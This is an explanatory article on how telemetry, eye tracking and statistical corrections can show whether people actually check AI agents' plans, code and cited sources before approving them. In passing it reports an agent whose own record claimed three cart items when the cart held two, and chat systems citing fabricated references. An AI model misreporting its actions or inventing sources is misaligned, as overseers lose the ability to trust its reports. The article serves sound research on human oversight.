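# Measuring whether people check AI output: clicks, glances, reading time and edits

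## What it means to check an AI's output, and what software records of it

AI systems now write plans, letters, program code and reports on their own work, and in most settings a person has to check that output before anyone relies on it. Checking, or verification, here means comparing the output with evidence or with the requirements of the task to decide whether it is right. Most of this work is looking and thinking, but afterwards companies and researchers usually have to rely on telemetry, also known as an interaction log, which is the time-stamped record that software keeps of a user's clicks, scrolling, typing and approvals. Researchers in human–computer interaction have been trying to work out how much of the checking they can reconstruct from these records.

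Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps with little help) to remove duplicate entries from her company's customer database. Before changing anything, the agent writes a 600-word plan, which fits entirely in a panel already open at the side of her screen. Three minutes later she clicks "Approve" under the chat, without having scrolled, clicked or typed in the panel. The log records only when the plan appeared and when she approved it. In three minutes she could have read the plan with some care or answered an email instead, and the log doesn't show which she did.

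Real products work much like this. The coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) have a "plan mode" in which the agent studies the code and proposes changes, which the developer then approves or revises. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel. The plan appears in its own pane, and the agent starts changing the workbook only when the user clicks "Execute Plan".

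Organisations treat that click as a safeguard against the agent's errors, reasoning that a person looked at the plan and let it proceed. Some AI laws also provide for a human overseer. But the click is a safeguard only if the person would have noticed a bad plan. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, point out that users must find an error before they can take control and correct it. They studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for an agent that uses a web browser, and concluded that the usual display of steps and summaries creates "an illusion of accountability".

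In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners who approve plans as part of their work. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or simply passing through them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Ten people from the researchers' own networks are not enough to estimate how common these habits are. Some of the skimming was also sensible, because someone who doesn't read a plan may still check the work carefully later. One practitioner, for example, spent less than five minutes on a plan but went through the resulting code line by line.

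### From display to action

A person may take several steps after the plan appears and before clicking "Approve". People skip some steps and return to others, so the order below is idealised, but it is useful because the steps have to be measured with different instruments.

| Step | In the office manager's case | What could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | The plan appears on her screen | A display event in the log; snapshots of the visible part of the window |
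| Looked at | Her eyes rest on the panel | An eye tracker |
| Read | Her eyes move through the sentences | An eye tracker precise enough to assign her gaze to single words |
| Understood | She could say which records the agent will delete | Questions about the plan, with no chance to look back |
| Compared with evidence | She looks up some of those records in the database | Logs of files opened and tests run; a screen recording |
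| Judged | She concludes that the plan is safe, or that it is not | Her own account; her response to a planted error, a known mistake that researchers put in on purpose |
| Acted on | She approves, rejects or changes the plan | An ordinary log |

An ordinary log records the first and last steps in this table well and the middle steps poorly. Recording even the first step takes deliberate work. For *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of AI code completion, researchers made their tool log a time-stamped event called Suggestion_Shown whenever a suggestion appeared. This event shows that the software displayed the text, but the user may not have looked at it.

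Looking is harder to record because it needs no action. A glance, a brief look at something already on the screen, leaves no event in an ordinary log. Eye trackers record fixations, the short periods in which the eye stays nearly still on one spot. *EyeLiveMetrics* (2026) describes a browser plug-in that gives fixation and reading measures for each word on a web page, once the experimenter has calibrated the tracker to the user's eyes. In logs, "dwell time" means how long an item stays on the screen, but in eye-tracking studies it means how long the eyes rest on it. In the running example, the logged dwell time is at least three minutes, while the eye-tracking dwell time could be anything from zero to nearly all of that.

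People can look at a text without taking it in, so measuring understanding requires a test. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 62 participants write an announcement or a recruitment post with a chatbot, then asked them four-option questions about the drafts they had just submitted. Participants answered 74% of 1,187 questions correctly. Blind guessing would get a quarter right, so they probably recognised fewer than 74% of the facts. Recognising a fact is also the least demanding form of knowing it, and Mei and colleagues distinguish it from understanding what the fact means and from using it in a decision.

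A person can read and understand a text without verifying it. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant was ordering food through the agent, whose record of its own actions listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. The participant had understood the record but had not checked it against the browser view, which the interface displayed alongside it.

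*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed the later steps more closely than most studies. Its 36 participants completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. In 65 of the 71 such tasks with a usable outcome, the participant did at least some checking beyond the mandatory test. The checking addressed a risk that came from the task's requirements in 40 tasks, produced evidence capable of exposing the defect in 35, and led the participant to recognise the defect in 30. In the other five tasks with such evidence, the participant misread it. Participants fixed the defect in 28 tasks, 26 of them through these steps and two without such a targeted test. Counting any extra checking would therefore give a rate of 92%, although only 39% of the defects were fixed. To separate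 useful checks from generic ones, the researchers had to read participants' messages and test code by hand and watch video for the unclear cases.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three levels of oversight. *Perceived* oversight is how carefully people say they checked, *behavioural* oversight is what they observably did, and *effective* oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. Logs provide direct evidence only of behavioural oversight.

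### Engagement and verification

Much of the literature uses "engagement" as a loose term for the attention or effort someone gives to an AI-generated artefact, meaning whatever the system has produced for inspection. Its meaning varies between studies. Mei and colleagues built an index from six kinds of action, including clicking near a passage, returning to it and revising it. *How do people plan digitally* (Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a study of a planner app that did not concern AI oversight, sorted users into engagement profiles using measures such as how many tasks they created and how many days they were active. Neither approach requires users to compare anything with evidence.

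One person can engage with an AI's output more than another person does and still verify it less. The office manager could spend half an hour with her plan, rewording its headings and asking the agent for a shorter summary, without ever opening the database. A colleague who knows the customer records might spot the one dangerous line in ten seconds.

A similar gap appears in the experiment that Felder and colleagues ran after their interviews. Sixteen developers reviewed one plan in an ordinary plan mode and another in Waypoint, a review tool that lets the reader comment on single passages. Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, including the time the agent spent revising. Participants were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan. Scores on a three-question comprehension quiz did not differ significantly between the two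 conditions. Such a short quiz with so few people could have missed a modest gain, but the extra time and confidence do not show that participants understood more. With Waypoint, they made 20 requests for tests, acceptance criteria or evidence, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and 7 requests about presentation, compared with 12. These counts are a closer measure of verification than review time because they depend on what people were trying to find out.

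The same experiment shows that counting only direct edits can make it seem that almost no review took place. A direct edit is a change that the user makes to the artefact itself, as opposed to a click, a rating or a new request to the AI. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an imaginary user who deletes an irrelevant debt category from her household budget plan. Felder and colleagues' participants left 56 comments with Waypoint but made only two direct edits to the plan's text.

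### How an event log comes about

Telemetry in its broadest sense is anything programmers build into a system to find out how it is working; SE Radio's *Episode 455 Jamie Riedesel on Software Telemetry* (2021) traces it back to the blinking indicator lights of early computers. A modern interface records only the actions that its developers choose to track. For each one, they add an event listener, a piece of code that waits for the action and then writes a line with the time and a few details.

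Mei and colleagues used a web page that recorded the position of the mouse pointer about ten times a second, along with clicks, scrolling, text selection, copying, pasting, insertions and deletions. It also saved a snapshot whenever the text or the visible part of it changed. An average session produced about 3,526 events and 8,245 snapshots. The page marked users as idle after 30 seconds without activity, which is a reasonable convention, but it also counts people as idle if they read for that long without using the mouse or keyboard.

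Logs from commercial agents are collected for other purposes. Anthropic's *Monitoring* guide presents Claude Code's telemetry as a way to track usage, costs and tool activity. An event list from Anthropic includes the length of each prompt, the duration of each tool action, whether the action was accepted or rejected, and the source of that decision, which may be a configuration setting. For Cowork, another Anthropic agent, *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* distinguishes actions that the user approved from those that started automatically under existing permissions. Administrators need that distinction because an "accept" in a log need not come from a person.

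When a log shows no activity, it may therefore mean either that the user paid no attention or that the software didn't record what the user did. Waypoint recorded comments, edits and the time each section spent in view, but the ordinary plan modes exposed no comparable events, so Felder and colleagues did not compare the two on those measures. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), which tested two tools that explain security warnings in code, reports usage separately for each tool for the same reason. In the planner app of Halder and colleagues, a task that somebody finished but never ticked off looks the same as an abandoned one. The app may also have recorded actions that users didn't take. One task had 1,105 recorded reschedulings, and the researchers suspect that the app itself was rolling repeated tasks forward.

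What the interface shows by default also determines which acts of reading are logged. If the office manager's panel had started closed, she would have had to open it, and the log would have a third line. Participants in *Seeing to Think* (2026) clicked on source markers significantly more often when the sources were collapsed. An event's label can also misrepresent what the user was doing. During early testing of *Plover* (2026), an interface for agents that operate other software, one tester had to keep clicking the edit icon just to read the full steps of a plan. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for assessing fairness, found that hover and click counts were poor predictors because curious users and confused users produced the same behaviour.

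### The case for logs

Despite these gaps, logs remain the most widely used evidence, partly because software often records them already. *The Bones of the System* (Barik, DeLine and colleagues, 2016) documented a diverse set of activities at Microsoft that used event data. *Combining Structured Tasks and Behavioral Logs for Measuring AI's Impact on Cognition* (Zhi and Lee) compares the alternatives. Physiological sensors are mostly used in the laboratory, tests in the middle of a task may interrupt the thinking they are meant to measure, and people tend to overestimate themselves in questionnaires. Logs cost little and need no equipment beyond the system itself.

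Software records also cover people who don't answer surveys. Halder and colleagues had records of 24,265 tasks from 957 users, but only about 8% of users completed the follow-up questions. The response rate was 14.9% in the most engaged group and 5.1% in the least engaged, so a survey alone would have over-represented the most engaged users. Ratings inside a product are also sparse. Users of the research assistants in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) rated fewer than 2% of reports with a thumbs up or down, so the researchers used link clicks instead, which occurred on at least 15% of the reports from one of the tools.

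Logs also don't depend on people's memory or self-knowledge, and self-knowledge can be badly wrong. When participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues left a silent defect unfixed and rated their confidence, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. If they had been asked whether their solutions were sound, most of their answers would have been wrong.

Logs are more informative when paired with a measure of how well the person did. Zhi and Lee describe an experiment in which 393 people wrote an argumentative essay from a set of documents, some of them with a chatbot available from the start. Those with early access opened fewer documents while writing. That count is ambiguous by itself, as Zhi and Lee acknowledge, because a person may stop consulting sources after reading them carefully or after settling for the chatbot's framing. The essay scores helped to interpret it, since early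 access was associated with worse essays when time was sufficient. Participants' assessments of their critical thinking barely differed between the groups.

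## What can be inferred from a click, or from no click

The office manager didn't click in the plan panel. How strongly this suggests that she didn't read the plan depends on two facts that aren't in her log: how often people who read such a panel click in it, and how often people click in it without reading. Mei and colleagues call interaction traces "indirect and ambiguous proxies" for what is going on in a user's mind. A short formula can quantify this ambiguity. It comes from epidemiology, where a test misses some infected people and wrongly flags some healthy ones.

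Let *r* be the share of people who read the artefact, *a* the chance that a reader clicks, and *b* the chance that a non-reader clicks. Both groups contribute clicks, so the observed click rate *c* is

c = a·r + b·(1 − r)

In medical terms, *a* is the test's sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) and *b* is its false-positive rate (one minus its specificity). The values of *a*, *b* and *r* in the examples below are invented.

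### Equal reading, unequal clicks

Suppose a company tries two designs of the plan panel, and 60% of users read the plan in both. In one design, the panel starts closed. Nobody can read the plan without opening the panel, so *a* is 1. One in ten non-readers also opens it, perhaps out of habit, so *b* is 0.1. The click rate is 1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 64%.

In the other design, the panel starts open and readers have little reason to touch it. If 15% of them click anyway, for example to expand a step, and 5% of non-readers click by accident or to bring the window to the front, the click rate is 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 11%. Someone who counted clicks as reading would conclude that the closed panel had almost six times as many readers as the open one. Gaps of about this size do occur. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), participants hovered over an AI's sources between 3.8 and 26.7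 times each on average, depending on the layout.

The two designs also differ in what we can infer about one person from a click or its absence. Suppose 100 people use the open panel. Of the 60 who read the plan, 9 click and 51 don't. Of the 40 who don't read it, 2 click and 38 don't. So 51 of the 89 people who don't click, or 57%, read the plan. Without the log, we would estimate a 60% probability that any one user read it, so a missing click lowers the estimate by only 3 percentage points. With the closed panel, all 36 people who don't click are non-readers, so a missing click lowers the probability to zero.

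| | Panel closed at first | Panel open at first |
|---|---|---|
| Users who read the plan (*r*) | 60% | 60% |
| Readers who click (*a*) | 100% | 15% |
| Non-readers who click (*b*) | 10% | 5% |
| Click rate (*c*) | 64% | 11% |
| Chance that a user who clicked had read | 94% | 82% |
| Chance that a user who did not click had read | 0% | 57% |

The last two rows follow from Bayes' rule, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formulas for medical tests. With the open panel, a click is fairly good evidence that someone read, because readers click three times as often as non-readers. The absence of a click is very weak evidence that someone didn't read, because 85% of readers and 95% of non-readers don't click. The office manager's panel was open, so on these numbers the lack of a click in her log should only slightly lower the estimated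 probability that she read the plan.

Researchers can easily read too much into a missing click. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, only 6 of 16 participants with usable logs opened an optional layer of detail, and the researchers inferred that the short default explanation "answered most findings on its own". That may be right, but participants who had lost interest or wrongly thought they understood would have left the same log. Participants using that version of the tool correctly classified an average of 53% of the warnings they reached, which doesn't suggest that the short explanation was enough.

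### Correcting the click rate

An analyst who knows *a* and *b* can recover the share of readers by solving the formula for *r*:

c = a·r + b − b·r

c − b = (a − b)·r

r = (c − b) / (a − b)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The correction works for both panels in the example. It gives (0.64 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 60% for the closed panel and (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.15 − 0.05) = 60% for the open panel.

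If the share of readers went from 0% to 100%, the click rate would rise from 10% to 100% with the closed panel but only from 5% to 15% with the open one. The correction for the open panel therefore divides by a range of ten percentage points, or 0.10, which multiplies any error in the click rate by ten.

Errors in *a* distort the estimate even more. If the analyst believes that 10% of readers click in the open panel when the true figure is 15%, the correction gives 0.06 / 0.05, which would mean that 120% of users read the plan. An error of the same size for the closed panel, 0.95 instead of 1, moves the estimate only from 60% to 64%.

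An impossible estimate rules out the assumed error rates, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Here the overall click rate is an average over readers and non-readers, so it can't be 11% if readers click 10% of the time and non-readers less. Smaller errors can go unnoticed because the estimate still looks reasonable. It is 86% if *a* is taken as 0.12 and 40% if *a* is taken as 0.20.

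If *a* and *b* are equal, as with a panel that has nothing to click, the denominator is zero and clicks carry no information about reading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a related problem in monitoring AI agents that handle transactions. An automated check reported no defects in one batch, although human reviewers had confirmed 23, and no reweighting of zero reports could have revealed them.

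To estimate *a* and *b*, researchers have to find out by other means, such as an eye tracker, who read and who did not, and then count the clicks in each group. Edwards and colleagues suspect that the lack of such data is the largest barrier to using the correction. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's error rates lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in a separate study.

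The error rates from the calibration study also have to apply to the people in the log. That is a strong assumption for clicks, since someone wearing an eye tracker in a laboratory may explore a panel more dutifully than someone approving the ninth plan of the afternoon. Without calibration data, an analyst can still try a range of plausible values and report the range of results. For the open panel, if *a* could be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.20, the estimated share of users who read the plan would range from 40% to 86%.

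### Whether clicks give a minimum

Even as a lower bound on the share of people who read the plan, the click rate is reliable only if nobody clicks without reading. In that case *b* is zero and the formula reduces to c = a·r, which can never exceed *r*. If *b* is above zero, the click rate can exceed the share who read, as it does with the closed panel, where 64% click and 60% read. The same would happen with the open panel if hardly anyone read the plan. With 2% reading, the click rate would be 5.2%.

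The click rate overstates reading whenever the non-readers who click outnumber the readers who don't. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out the exact threshold for a parallel problem, in which one AI model marks another's answers and sometimes passes wrong ones or fails right ones. In the notation used here, clicks overstate reading when *r* is below b / (1 − a + b). That threshold is 5.6% for the open panel and 100% for the closed panel, so the closed panel's click rate is too high unless everyone reads. An analyst can't tell from the click rate alone whether *r* is below the threshold, because *r* is what the analyst is trying to find out.

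The click rate is no longer a floor at all if the question is how many people verify the plan. Suppose that, of 100 users, 20 compare the plan with the customer database, 40 only read it, and 40 do neither. For the closed panel, *a* is still 1, since those who verify must open the plan. But the 80 users who don't verify now include everyone who only reads, and 44 of them click, so *b* rises from 0.10 to 0.55. The click rate is still 64%, more than three times the share who verified anything. The gap between *a* and *b* has also halved, from 0.90 to 0.45, which makes any correction less stable.

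### Comparing two designs

Both *a* and *b* depend on the interface, so a new design usually changes them as well as any effect it has on reading. Click rates can then rank two designs in the wrong order. If 80% of users read the plan in the open panel and only 40% did in the closed one, the click rates would be 13% and 46%, and the company, going by clicks, would pick the closed panel even though half as many users read the plan there.

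Using one set of error rates for both designs can widen a false gap between them. If the company measured *a* and *b* for the closed panel and applied them to the open one, the correction would give (0.11 − 0.10) / 0.90, an estimated reading rate of about 1%. The false gap would grow from sixfold to more than fiftyfold.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data on AI graders. He compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one AI grader's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' marks with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Gemma 3. When the error rates were estimated separately for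 each model, the interval no longer excluded zero, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to be useful. Fiedler studied automated grading, but the same algebra applies to panels.

Software may also record clicks more reliably in one design than in another. If 11% of users click in each of two panels and one panel's code loses half of the click records, that panel's log will show 5.5%. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes three experiments at Microsoft in which differences in recording produced much or all of an apparent rise in clicks. In one, engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, yet users seemed to click more. Several browsers cancelled the message that logged a click if the user left the page before it was sent, and the delay gave more messages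 time to go out. In Safari the losses sometimes exceeded 50%. The engineers could detect the problem because Internet Explorer didn't cancel these messages, so a rise only in the other browsers suggested that logging was the cause. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2018) warns that records lost during upload or later processing can also create false differences between designs.

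Click counts also depend on how many things a design offers to click. In the study of security warnings, users of the older tool clicked 152 times on steps in the flow of data through the code. Users of the redesigned tool opened explanations of single steps 134 times, jumped to the code 106 times and viewed glossary entries 149 times. Some of these clicks had no counterpart in the older tool, so the redesign's total, about two and a half times as large, does not show that it was that much more engaging.

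When measurement errors differ between the groups being compared, the measured difference can be too large or too small. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the belief that measurement error only makes a real difference look smaller as one of five common myths.

### Following one design over time

Watching a single, unchanged interface avoids much of this. If *a* and *b* stay the same between two periods, subtracting one click rate from the other gives

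c₂ − c₁ = (a − b)·(r₂ − r₁)

As long as readers click more often than non-readers, the click rate rises and falls with reading. We can infer the direction of a change in reading without knowing *a* or *b*, but not its size. If reading of the open panel halved from 60% to 30%, the click rate would fall by only about a quarter, from 11% to 8%.

But people can change how they use an interface that stays the same. If readers of the open panel learned that they could read the whole plan without clicking, *a* might drop from 0.15 to 0.10. With 60% still reading, the click rate would again be 8%, the same as if half the readers had stopped. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* reports shifts of this kind. Between users' first and fourth queries, clicks on links to papers fell by 24% in a paper-search tool, while clicks on supporting evidence rose by 27% in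 a question-answering tool. The researchers think experienced users of the search tool got what they needed from the results list. This is plausible, but a loss of interest would also have reduced the clicks.

The AI may change too. Readers often click because something looks odd or unclear, so better plans can bring fewer clicks from people who read as carefully as before. Worse output can also bring more clicks. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that made the search engine Bing return very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. If an update changes the default view from closed to open, the click rate in the running example drops from 64% to 11% overnight, with no change in reading.

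However, Kohavi and colleagues found that most suspected learning and novelty effects in their experiments were due to chance. Even when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range expected at the end of the experiment. One of their checks is to repeat the analysis with only new users, who have had no time to learn. This helps test for learning, but not for the effects of changes in the AI or the default view.

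### Why large samples don't help

Random error, at least, averages out for companies with millions of users. If *a* and *b* were known exactly, the corrected estimate from 1,000 users of the open panel would be 60%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. With a million users, the margin would shrink to 0.6 points.

A larger sample doesn't reduce the bias. If the analyst takes *a* to be 0.12 instead of 0.15, a million users give an estimate of 86%, with a margin of 0.9 points. The true figure, 60%, is far outside that interval, and more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. More data wouldn't correct the raw comparison between the panels either, because it would only make the 64% and 11% more precise. Van Smeden and colleagues explain that more observations can make up for the precision lost to measurement error, though this sometimes takes a sample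 fifty times larger, but they don't remove the bias.

Extra data do help if they are used to measure *a* and *b*. Lee and colleagues note that once the main sample is very large, the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the calibration data. Suppose an eye-tracking study identifies 40 people who read the open panel, and 6 of them click. That gives the right value of *a*, 0.15, but the uncertainty in *a* alone adds a standard error of about 34 percentage points to the estimated share of users who read the panel, however many users the log covers. Reducing the 95% margin of error to ten points would take about 1,800 known readers, even if *b* were known exactly.

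## Click and hover logs: unseen glances and default views

Researchers who study how people use AI output usually count clicks and hovers (resting the pointer on an item) and use the counts to estimate how closely people looked. They seldom have the calibration data needed to correct these estimates. The accuracy of the estimates depends largely on how much people can read in the default view.

### Sources in AI answers

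Chat systems that search the web attach references to their answers so that readers can check claims against their sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine such systems for questions like why leaves change colour in autumn. The students had to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but the researchers told them nothing about the references. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates of the nine systems, at about 22% and 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap", in which users accept AI-generated content without validating it.

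Suppose a student reads the answer about leaves, notices the name of a well-known botanical garden beside the main claim, and decides that this is good enough. She has judged the source without hovering or clicking, so the log has no record of it. How much she could learn this way depended on the system. Ouyang and Narechania found that seven of the nine interfaces displayed references as text and five used numbers; some did both. Readers can see a site's name at a glance, but they have to hover over or click a bare number to learn what it refers to. Differences in hover rates between the systems may therefore partly reflect how much each one displayed by default.

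A low hover rate may be sensible when an answer has many references. In a separate test by the same researchers, ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the rates are shares of the references shown, a student who hovered over only the two most important ones would have a hover rate of 21%.

The click rate is better evidence on the narrower question of whether students opened the sources, because reading a cited page takes a click unless the student finds it through a separate search. The students probably opened few of them. A source's name, even a respectable one, is weak evidence that the page supports the claim, and some of the references that Ouyang and Narechania graded for quality were fabricated or inaccessible. The log is good evidence that these 12 students did little checking against the cited pages, but it can't show how many looked at the references or how many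 relied on what they already knew about leaves. The researchers note that mouse activity may be an incomplete proxy for attention.

The same question arises in much larger data from Pew Research Center, which analysed browsing records that 900 US adults agreed to share for March 2025. About 58% of them made at least one Google search that month that produced an AI summary, which often appears at the top of the results page. The records covered nearly 69,000 searches, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one, as PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users* also reports.

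In at least 91% of visits with a summary, the user clicked neither kind of link. Some of these users may have believed the summary at once, others may have compared it with the titles and excerpts of the results underneath, and others may not have read it at all. The browsing records don't distinguish between these cases. The 1% figure is a reliable measure of how often people open a source from the summary, because the sample is large and opening a source requires a click, but it is close to useless for measuring how often people question the summary.

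Part of the gap between 8% and 15% could also come from the kinds of question people asked. Google shows summaries for some searches and not for others, and people who look up a simple fact may not need to click, whether or not they see a summary. TheWrap's *Google’s AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half* presents the gap as an effect of the summaries.

### The same sources in four default views

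An experiment can remove that problem by giving people the same kind of task and changing only the display. In *Seeing to Think*, 372 people wrote short argumentative essays with an AI research assistant that cited web pages. Each source had a small marker in the text and a card with its title, site name and a short excerpt. The researchers randomly assigned participants to layouts that differed in how the cards appeared.

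| Average per participant | Cards hidden behind a button | Card appears on hovering over a marker | Cards listed below the answer | Cards beside the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on source markers | 4.03 | 1.22 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Hovers over source cards | 5.47 | 6.18 | 26.04 | 33.09 |
| Logged reading sessions | 4.48 | 1.22 | 2.23 | 2.61 |
| Citations in the essay | 5.42 | 5.41 | 5.50 | 5.50 |

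Users clicked markers about five times as often when the cards were hidden as when they were beside the answer, but hovered over cards about six times as often when they were beside the answer. A company would therefore choose hidden cards if it went by clicks, and cards beside the answer if it went by hovers. The number of citations in the essays hardly differed between layouts, but this is a blunt measure because the task required at least four.

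The researchers also compared how often people read the sources. They found the most reading sessions with hidden cards and suggested that deliberately expanding the content leads people to read more often. But in every layout the number of reading sessions equals, within rounding, the number of clicks on markers plus the number of clicks on cards. With hidden cards, for example, participants averaged 4.03 marker clicks and 0.46 card clicks, a total of 4.49. The software seems to have begun a reading session only when somebody clicked. A participant who spent ten minutes reading the excerpts beside the answer without clicking would then have had no reading sessions, so these figures can't show which layout led to more reading.

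Counting hovers, by contrast, overstates how often participants read the cards. The pointer may cross several cards on its way to something else. Participants could also cite a source by dragging its card into the essay, which puts the pointer on the card whether or not they read it.

In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, people clicked on sources most when the cards were hidden (0.85 clicks per person) and least when hovering over a marker brought up a preview (0.32). The researchers suggest that people who had seen the preview felt less need to click. If so, a display that answers readers' questions better will produce fewer clicks.

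In *Seeing to Think*, an AI grader also scored the essays for critical thinking. As the assistant cited more sources, scores for using those sources rose among people who had the cards beside the answer, relative to those with hidden cards. When there were few citations, people with visible cards tended to score worse. The researchers didn't control how many citations each person saw, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests. Still, people with visible cards clicked the fewest markers yet did comparatively well when there were the most citations, which is evidence against using clicks to measure attention to sources.

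People can miss information even when the default view shows it. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), 40 people read news that carried a statement about the use of AI. In interviews afterwards, six of them said they hadn't noticed or read the statement in at least one session. A click log would not have distinguished these six from the other participants.

AI agents' plans are also often visible by default. Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet tool shows the plan above the chat during both planning and execution. They limited the plan to seven one-sentence steps to make it easy to read and edit. While the agent works, the status of each step changes from "pending" to "in progress" to "done". Users can follow all of this with no click except the one that starts the work, so their reading goes unrecorded. The same was true of the ordinary plan modes that Felder and colleagues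 tested.

The number of requests users make to the agent doesn't show whether they checked its plan either. Kumar and colleagues had 24 people work both with and without the plan mode. With it, people went through fewer rounds of refinement, and the finished workbooks were of similar quality. The researchers point to the agent's clarifying questions, which drew out people's requirements earlier. Fewer requests could also mean that users caught problems in the plan before the agent started, or that they approved the plan unread and were content with the result.

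### Optional detail that few people open

Designers who put the essentials in the default view may take a low click count as a good sign. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, the redesigned tool explained each security warning with a one-sentence summary, followed by short sections on what the problem was, why it mattered, where it occurred and how to fix it. An optional "deep dive" covered the mechanism, why naive fixes fail and unusual cases. Only six of 16 participants opened the deep dive, 12 times in total, and the researchers inferred that the short version was usually enough.

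Participants may instead have left the deep dive unexamined because they were short of time. They had 15 minutes for five warnings, but the median warning took 3.5 minutes, a pace at which five would take more than 17. Only one person finished all five with both tools. When short of time, people may skip optional text even if the short version leaves them unsure. The researchers raised a similar concern when explaining why they hadn't predicted which tool would do better, writing that the shorter explanation could "hurt by placing essential detail behind an opt-in tier".

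The number 12 is larger than it looks, because the 16 people may have opened the deep dive for as many as three in ten of their warnings. Across the experiment, participants decided on an average of 2.6 warnings with each tool, and at that rate these 16 would have dealt with about 41. Whether they opened it too rarely depends on how many warnings called for more detail, which the log doesn't record.

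The researchers are otherwise careful about the logs. They don't compare the two tools' unequal logs, and they warn against concluding from the counts that either tool caused better outcomes. But the redesigned tool was effectively missing the timer that should have recorded how long the explanation panel stayed in view, which matters directly for the claim about the short version. Without it, the logs can't distinguish someone who spent two minutes on the short explanation before skipping the deep dive from someone who skipped it after two seconds.

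The fixes participants proposed are more informative. Two graders, who didn't know which tool each participant had used, rated 41% of the fixes correct with the redesigned tool and 19% with the older one. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069), and the tools differed in many ways. If the difference is real, at least some participants must have read and used the explanations. The redesign did not clearly help participants tell real warnings from false ones, as their average accuracy was 53% with the redesigned tool and 46% with the older one. The short explanation may therefore have been enough to help participants fix a flaw but not to help them decide whether there was one.

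Some checking probably took place outside the explanation panel. In interviews, participants said they based their trust on their own reading of the code. The tool highlighted the suspicious line in the editor, where a developer could study it for minutes without using the panel.

### When a glance leaves a record

Two projects on health apps show what is needed to detect people who read without clicking. In *Designing for the Moment*, Hassanzadeh, Haag and colleagues (2026) sent 22 adults one WhatsApp message a day for 14 days. Each message suggested an action that takes about a minute, such as stretching or drinking water, and linked to an optional video. They wrote the text so that people could follow it without the video. Participants clicked 223 of the 308 links (72.4%) but reported completing 254 of the 308 tasks (82.5%).

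Participants must therefore have completed at least 31 tasks without opening the video. The true number could be as high as 85, the number of unclicked links, because some people who watched a video may not have done the task. The gap was widest for healthy eating, which included tasks that few people need a video for, such as drinking a glass of water. Participants reported completing 87% of the healthy eating tasks on average and clicked 70% of the links.

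Hassanzadeh and colleagues could see this gap because they had asked participants for a "Done" reply that didn't depend on the link. But the replies were self-reports. Nobody checked whether participants did the tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have been more diligent because they were in a study. One participant had no "mental space" for a breathing exercise and drank water instead, so even an honest "Done" might refer to a different task.

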